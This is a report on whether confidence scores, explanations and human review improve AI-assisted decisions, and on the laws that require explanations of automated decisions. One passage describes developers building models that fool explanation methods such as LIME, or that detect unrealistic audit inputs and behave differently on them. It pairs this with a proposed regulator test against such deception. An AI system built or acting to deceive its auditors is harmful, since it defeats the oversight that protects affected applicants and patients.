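A confidence score takes less effort to read than an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence score. The researchers noted that earlier studies in favour of explanations had used systems much more accurate than their users, so the users would have done better by always following the advice. They therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate.

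In one study, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. People who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

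Everyone who received advice in that experiment also saw the confidence score, so the results don't show that the score itself helped. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave ten visual puzzles to 100 people in five equal groups, including one that saw only the AI's answer. Unaided people solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI solved 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while people who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2%. That difference was not quite statistically significant, and the probabilities and explanations came from different AI systems.

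Confidence displays can also discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of them wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw a colour for each word. No display improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and 61.7% to 64.8% with one. Colouring the words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. With a score for each step, people opened a link to check the answer on 32% of questions, down from 56%. The researchers suggest that the scores may have failed to help because confidence was often high when the model, gpt-4o-mini, was wrong.

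### What readers infer from wording

Most chatbot users see no confidence score and have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users lose this way. They calculated three language models' confidence from token probabilities, then asked people to read the models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

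The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Readers responded to phrases such as "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that matched its wording to its confidence by selecting only responses in which the two happened to match. Readers then judged more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers did not improve. Most readers lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

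### When a signal helps

Supporters of explanations can reply that such experiments use poor explanations, untrained readers or tasks in which the person could not have caught the error. The last objection clearly applies to many of Steyvers and colleagues' participants. An accurate warning can give such people reason to distrust an answer, but it can't give them a better one. They could still benefit if they were free to ask an expert.

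The book-review task in Bansal and colleagues' study supports the same objection. On this task, unlike the others, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and the researchers suggest that seeing obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

Cohen and colleagues found that the quality of the explanation matters too. They gave 80 people law-school logic questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right 60% of the time.

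| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the model's explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score above the model's own 60%. Explanations may have worked better here than on the visual puzzles because people can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group missed more than half of the model's errors.

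Other studies also suggest that explanations help most when they give readers something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a trivia-style question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%, while confidence was a weak predictor of switching. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. But a source can appear to support a wrong answer, as it did for the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study.

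### What a human reviewer can add

Rules that require human review are based on the assumption that the reviewer will improve on the system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved on people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

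Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and used AI agents to search for papers and extract data. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. This does not show that explanations help people catch errors, because people working with an AI more accurate than they are can improve just by agreeing with it more often.

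Human review can lower accuracy. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the model. But reviewers are there mainly for the cases the system gets wrong, and average accuracy over all cases is a poor measure of how well they handle those.

Even experts can do badly when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, probably far more than a hospital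 would tolerate.

A trial of a real system for lung pathology found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that wrong AI outputs led pathologists into error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled pathologists in 10% of the cases where it was wrong. If the system were wrong more often in new conditions, the harm could rise even if the pathologists stayed just as careful.

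Regulators who rely on human review should therefore ask for tests of the reviewer and the system together, with enough wrong outputs to measure how many the reviewer catches. The tests should give reviewers the same time, information and explanations they will have in practice. They should also include unfamiliar cases, because a reviewer who catches ordinary mistakes may miss those caused by a change in conditions.

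Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which cases people see than as a number to show them. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer had counted otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves. The gain would have come entirely from keeping more of the AI's right answers. The policy would have corrected fewer of the AI's errors, 31.2% instead of 37.5%, so its advantage would shrink if the AI were wrong more often.

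## Where explanation is already a condition of use

Several laws already require organisations to explain their AI systems' decisions. Most are meant to let someone who is refused a loan or a contract challenge the refusal, rather than to help a reviewer catch errors that a system makes with high confidence. Some laws bar a system from use until it complies, while under others its owner can only be penalised later.

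| Rule | Who gets the explanation | Effect of failing to comply | Confidence or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The person affected | Orders and fines afterwards | Not required |
| EU AI Act, requirements for high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | No sale or use, from December 2027 at the earliest | Tested accuracy and known limits |
| EU AI Act, right to explanation | The person affected | Enforcement afterwards | Not required |
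| US credit law | The applicant refused credit | Damages and enforcement afterwards | Not required |
| US medical software law | The health professional | The software counts as a medical device | Limits, in guidance only |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The institution's staff and its supervisor | Action by the supervisor | Limits and monitoring |
| European aviation guidance | Pilots and other users | Approval may fail | Warnings outside the operating limits |

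### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble mentions an explanation of the individual decision, and lawyers disputed for years whether the regulation created a right to one.

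In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case of a woman, called CK in the judgment, who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that certain data about her had received equal weight. The score suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy.

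The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The owner of a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends may therefore still have to explain the calculation in plain words to satisfy the law.

The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires 500 points and calculates

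score = 300 + 2 × months at current address + 0.1 × monthly income in euros

An applicant with 30 months at her address and an income of €1,200 gets 300 + 60 + 120 = 480 points. The lender could tell her that ten more months at the address, or €200 more income, would have been enough. Anyone who can run the model can verify this, even if the model is not readable. But like SHAP and LIME, this method can mislead if the changed data describe a person who could not exist.

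An explanation also has to be true, and CK could not check hers. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she would need the formula, the values it gave her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. Dun & Bradstreet objected that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this objection must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Someone outside the company can therefore compare the explanation with the real calculation.

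The right can also cover a score that one company produces and another uses. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. But neither the right nor the 2025 ruling requires anyone to state how likely a score is to be wrong.

### The AI Act

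The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to systems it classes as high-risk. These are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, or AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 16, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to show that a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

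The requirements for disclosing a system's limits are stricter than those for explaining its output. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, but they need to describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". An opaque network could therefore comply if its provider documented it well.

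The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that a system must perform consistently throughout its lifetime and be as resilient as possible to errors, but the article does not require a confidence estimate for each output. A provider could declare a high overall accuracy for a system that does badly on unfamiliar patients. The provider would have to mention this weakness if it could foresee it, but the system would not have to flag those patients.

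*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the Act's aim for human oversight, which is to reduce risks that persist despite the other requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't set a share of errors they must catch, and the experiments on human review give little reason to think awareness alone is enough. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

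These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason is that the technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were late. A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which providers and public authorities must make compliant by August 2030. A bank could introduce an opaque scoring model in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting these requirements, as long as its design did not change significantly.

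According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the AI Act also gives people the right to an explanation of a decision based on an Annex III system if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR, the article applies even when a person made the final decision. But a bank could perhaps satisfy it by explaining how its loan officer weighed the model's score, without explaining how the model produced that score.

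The start date of this right is unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not list the article among the postponed provisions. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

Opinions differ on how useful the right will be. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, campaigned for it and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing why an organisation made them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion arguing that the article may have little practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a similar right.

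### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

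The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a scored application. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed or for all applicants. In the invented example below, the pass mark is 110.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 42 | 65 |
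| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| Payment record | 45 | 39 | 48 |
| Total | 95 | 111 | 141 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 20 points short on residence and only 2 on income. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points short on income and 18 on residence. Both methods describe the scoring system correctly, but they give different main reasons. The first comparison is probably more useful to her, because the people who barely passed had the passing results closest to hers.

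When the score is a sum like this one, the second method gives the same sizes as SHAP would if it used all applicants as the comparison. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a lender using one needs SHAP or another post hoc method, and some evidence that its results are accurate.

The CFPB once made explanation a condition of using such models. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders that they could not use an algorithm if it was too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. In a note, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

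A second circular, published in the official register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with explanations that do not give the actual reason for a rejection. If an algorithm rejects applicants because of their profession, a lender that gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if it believes that profession predicts income. A lender also cannot tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form.

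The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The circulars had created no new duties, and withdrawing them did not repeal the law. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the bureau no longer publishes its conclusion that a lender unable to do so must not use the model.

Credit notices are a limited check on a model's errors because they go only to people who are refused or offered worse terms. If a change in the economy leads a model to approve people who can't repay, no notice will reveal it. But a wrongly refused applicant may know something the lender does not, such as that a debt on her record belongs to somebody else. She is then better placed to catch the mistake than most of the reviewers in the experiments, who knew their cases only from information on a screen.

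### Medical software that doctors can check

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely mainly on them when making a decision about a patient.

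A program that recommends an antibiotic might qualify for the exemption if it shows the treatment guideline and laboratory results it used. A network that reads chest X-rays can't qualify, even with a good explanation of its output, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can still allow the network on the market if its developer provides enough evidence that it is safe and effective. The Act doesn't require an explanation for that approval.

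The law thus lets a developer bring a system to market on either side's terms. The developer can provide reasons that a doctor is able to check, as Rudin would want, or submit the device for a regulator's review, which is closer to London's approach. The first route is riskier if doctors do not check, or if a source appears to support a wrong answer, as in Chanda and colleagues' study. The exemption depends on what the developer intends doctors to do, and does not require measuring whether they do it.

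The FDA's nonbinding 2022 guidance on the exemption also recommends providing information about the software's limits, by describing the data behind the software and the results of clinical tests, and by alerting the doctor to missing or unexpected values in a patient's record. A warning about unexpected values is a simple form of out-of-distribution detection.

### Banks and aircraft

Canada's Guideline E-23 covers every kind of model that federally regulated banks and insurers use, including AI. The country's financial supervisor published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions must give each model a risk rating and apply stricter controls to riskier ones. They are expected to have models reviewed independently, record each model's limitations and watch for a decline in performance. The guideline treats opacity as one source of risk among several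 and does not ban black-box models. How much explanation a model needs depends on its use.

Aviation guidance is more specific about unfamiliar inputs. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second version of its machine learning guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system should work, such as altitude range, visibility and runway type. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions and alert the user when they don't. It should also give pilots relevant explanations early enough to act on them.

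Of the rules examined here, this guidance comes closest to NIST's combination of explanations and knowledge limits. It is not yet binding, but developers have good reason to follow it because they need EASA's approval before an airline can fly with their system. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning the approach into formal specifications. The monitoring has the same technical limits as any other detector. It can easily check that visibility is above a minimum, but recognising an unforeseen object on a runway is harder.

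### The case for blocking use

The main argument for a blocking requirement is that penalties often come too late. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained CK's assessment properly. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to, although the company had provided nothing new. The European ruling came in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian one, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. A person who needs a phone contract or a loan can't wait that long, and the harm from a wrong diagnosis may be impossible to remedy.

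Penalties also deter only companies that expect to face them. If a lender saves $2 million by not making its model explainable, and has a 10% chance of paying a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty is $1 million, so breaking the rule is profitable. A blocking requirement means the lender must produce the evidence before it earns anything from the model.

Asking for explanations early also gives developers a reason to choose a model they can explain. The pneumonia researchers could reject their neural networks because no hospital depended on the networks yet. Once a company has built its business around an opaque model, replacing the model is much more expensive.

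These arguments are strongest where someone independent checks the evidence. The AI Act lets providers assess themselves for most Annex III uses. A blocking rule that relies on self-assessment may stop a careful company that finds a problem and let a careless one go ahead.

### What a blocking requirement costs

A strict requirement can exclude the more accurate system. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with a disease, an opaque model misses 50 and a readable one misses 80. At a hospital like the one that supplied the training data, requiring the readable model means 30 more missed cases. At an unusual hospital, the opaque model might miss 150 and the readable one 90, so the requirement would prevent 60 missed cases. If a share s of patients were at unusual hospitals, the requirement would do more good than harm only if

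60 × s > 30 × (1 − s)

which means that s must be above one third. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the readable model copes better with new conditions, which readability does not guarantee. But it shows why London and Rudin can disagree even if both want to minimise missed diagnoses. Rudin's proposed law avoids the loss because it applies only where a readable model is equally accurate, provided that the accuracy test includes the conditions in which the model will work.

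Another drawback is that companies write some explanations mainly to satisfy the rule. "Equal weighting" sounded like an explanation of CK's assessment but did not let her understand or challenge it. A ticked box on a standard form can fail in the same way. A false reason may do more harm than no reason. If an applicant reads that she has not lived at her address long enough, she may wait two years before reapplying, even though the model rejected her because of her profession.

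A requirement that accepts any standard method of explanation also offers little protection from dishonest developers, who can build a model to fool the method, as Slack and colleagues did with LIME. A regulator could make such deception harder by taking a random sample of refusals, changing the factor named in each notice to a realistic value that should be good enough, and running the model again. If the decisions rarely changed, the stated reasons would probably be wrong or incomplete. The test would have to use realistic applicants, because a developer could build the model to detect unrealistic ones and treat them differently.

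The rules also create administrative work. The European Union justified its delay partly by saying that compliance was more burdensome than expected, but that burden comes from preparing for the rules and does not show how they affect AI systems. Nobody can yet measure how the AI Act's high-risk requirements affect accuracy or harm, because they do not apply until December 2027. Guideline E-23 is also not yet in force, so its effects cannot be measured either. CK's case shows that one company gave a poor explanation under the GDPR and that enforcement was slow, but it cannot show how often explanations help people overturn mistakes. Measuring that would require comparing similar people who did and did not receive useful reasons, to see how often they challenged decisions and how often those decisions were corrected.

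### Alternatives already in use

Regulators can limit a system's approval to stated conditions. The FDA authorises a device for a particular use, much as London proposed for medical AI, and the AI Act requires providers to state an intended purpose. Aviation guidance adds a monitor that warns when conditions change, a warning that drug labels cannot give. Without such a monitor, the restriction depends on users noticing when a patient or place is outside the approved conditions.

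Approval processes also have to cover models that change, because a retrained model may behave differently in conditions that the original tests left out. US law lets a device's developer submit a plan for future changes, including the tests each new version must pass, so that updates covered by the plan don't each need new approval. The AI Act similarly requires providers to list in the instructions any changes they planned before the first assessment. Such plans help only if the tests include the conditions in which the new version will be used.

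Monitoring after release can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for it. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Commission must still publish guidance on what the plan should contain. To be useful, that guidance would have to address cases where the outcome is learned late or never. For example, a lender learns whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. Lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse would provide the missing information but cause some extra defaults.

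Other rules are stricter when the stakes are higher. Guideline E-23 does this through its risk ratings, and under the AI Act, human oversight should match a system's risks, independence and context of use. A film recommender therefore doesn't need the same evidence as a system that helps diagnose cancer. But the AI Act's categories depend mainly on what a system is for, not on how unfamiliar its inputs are. A hiring model falls into the same category whether it is used in the country whose applicants it was trained on or in one where it has never processed an application, although the second use needs much more testing.
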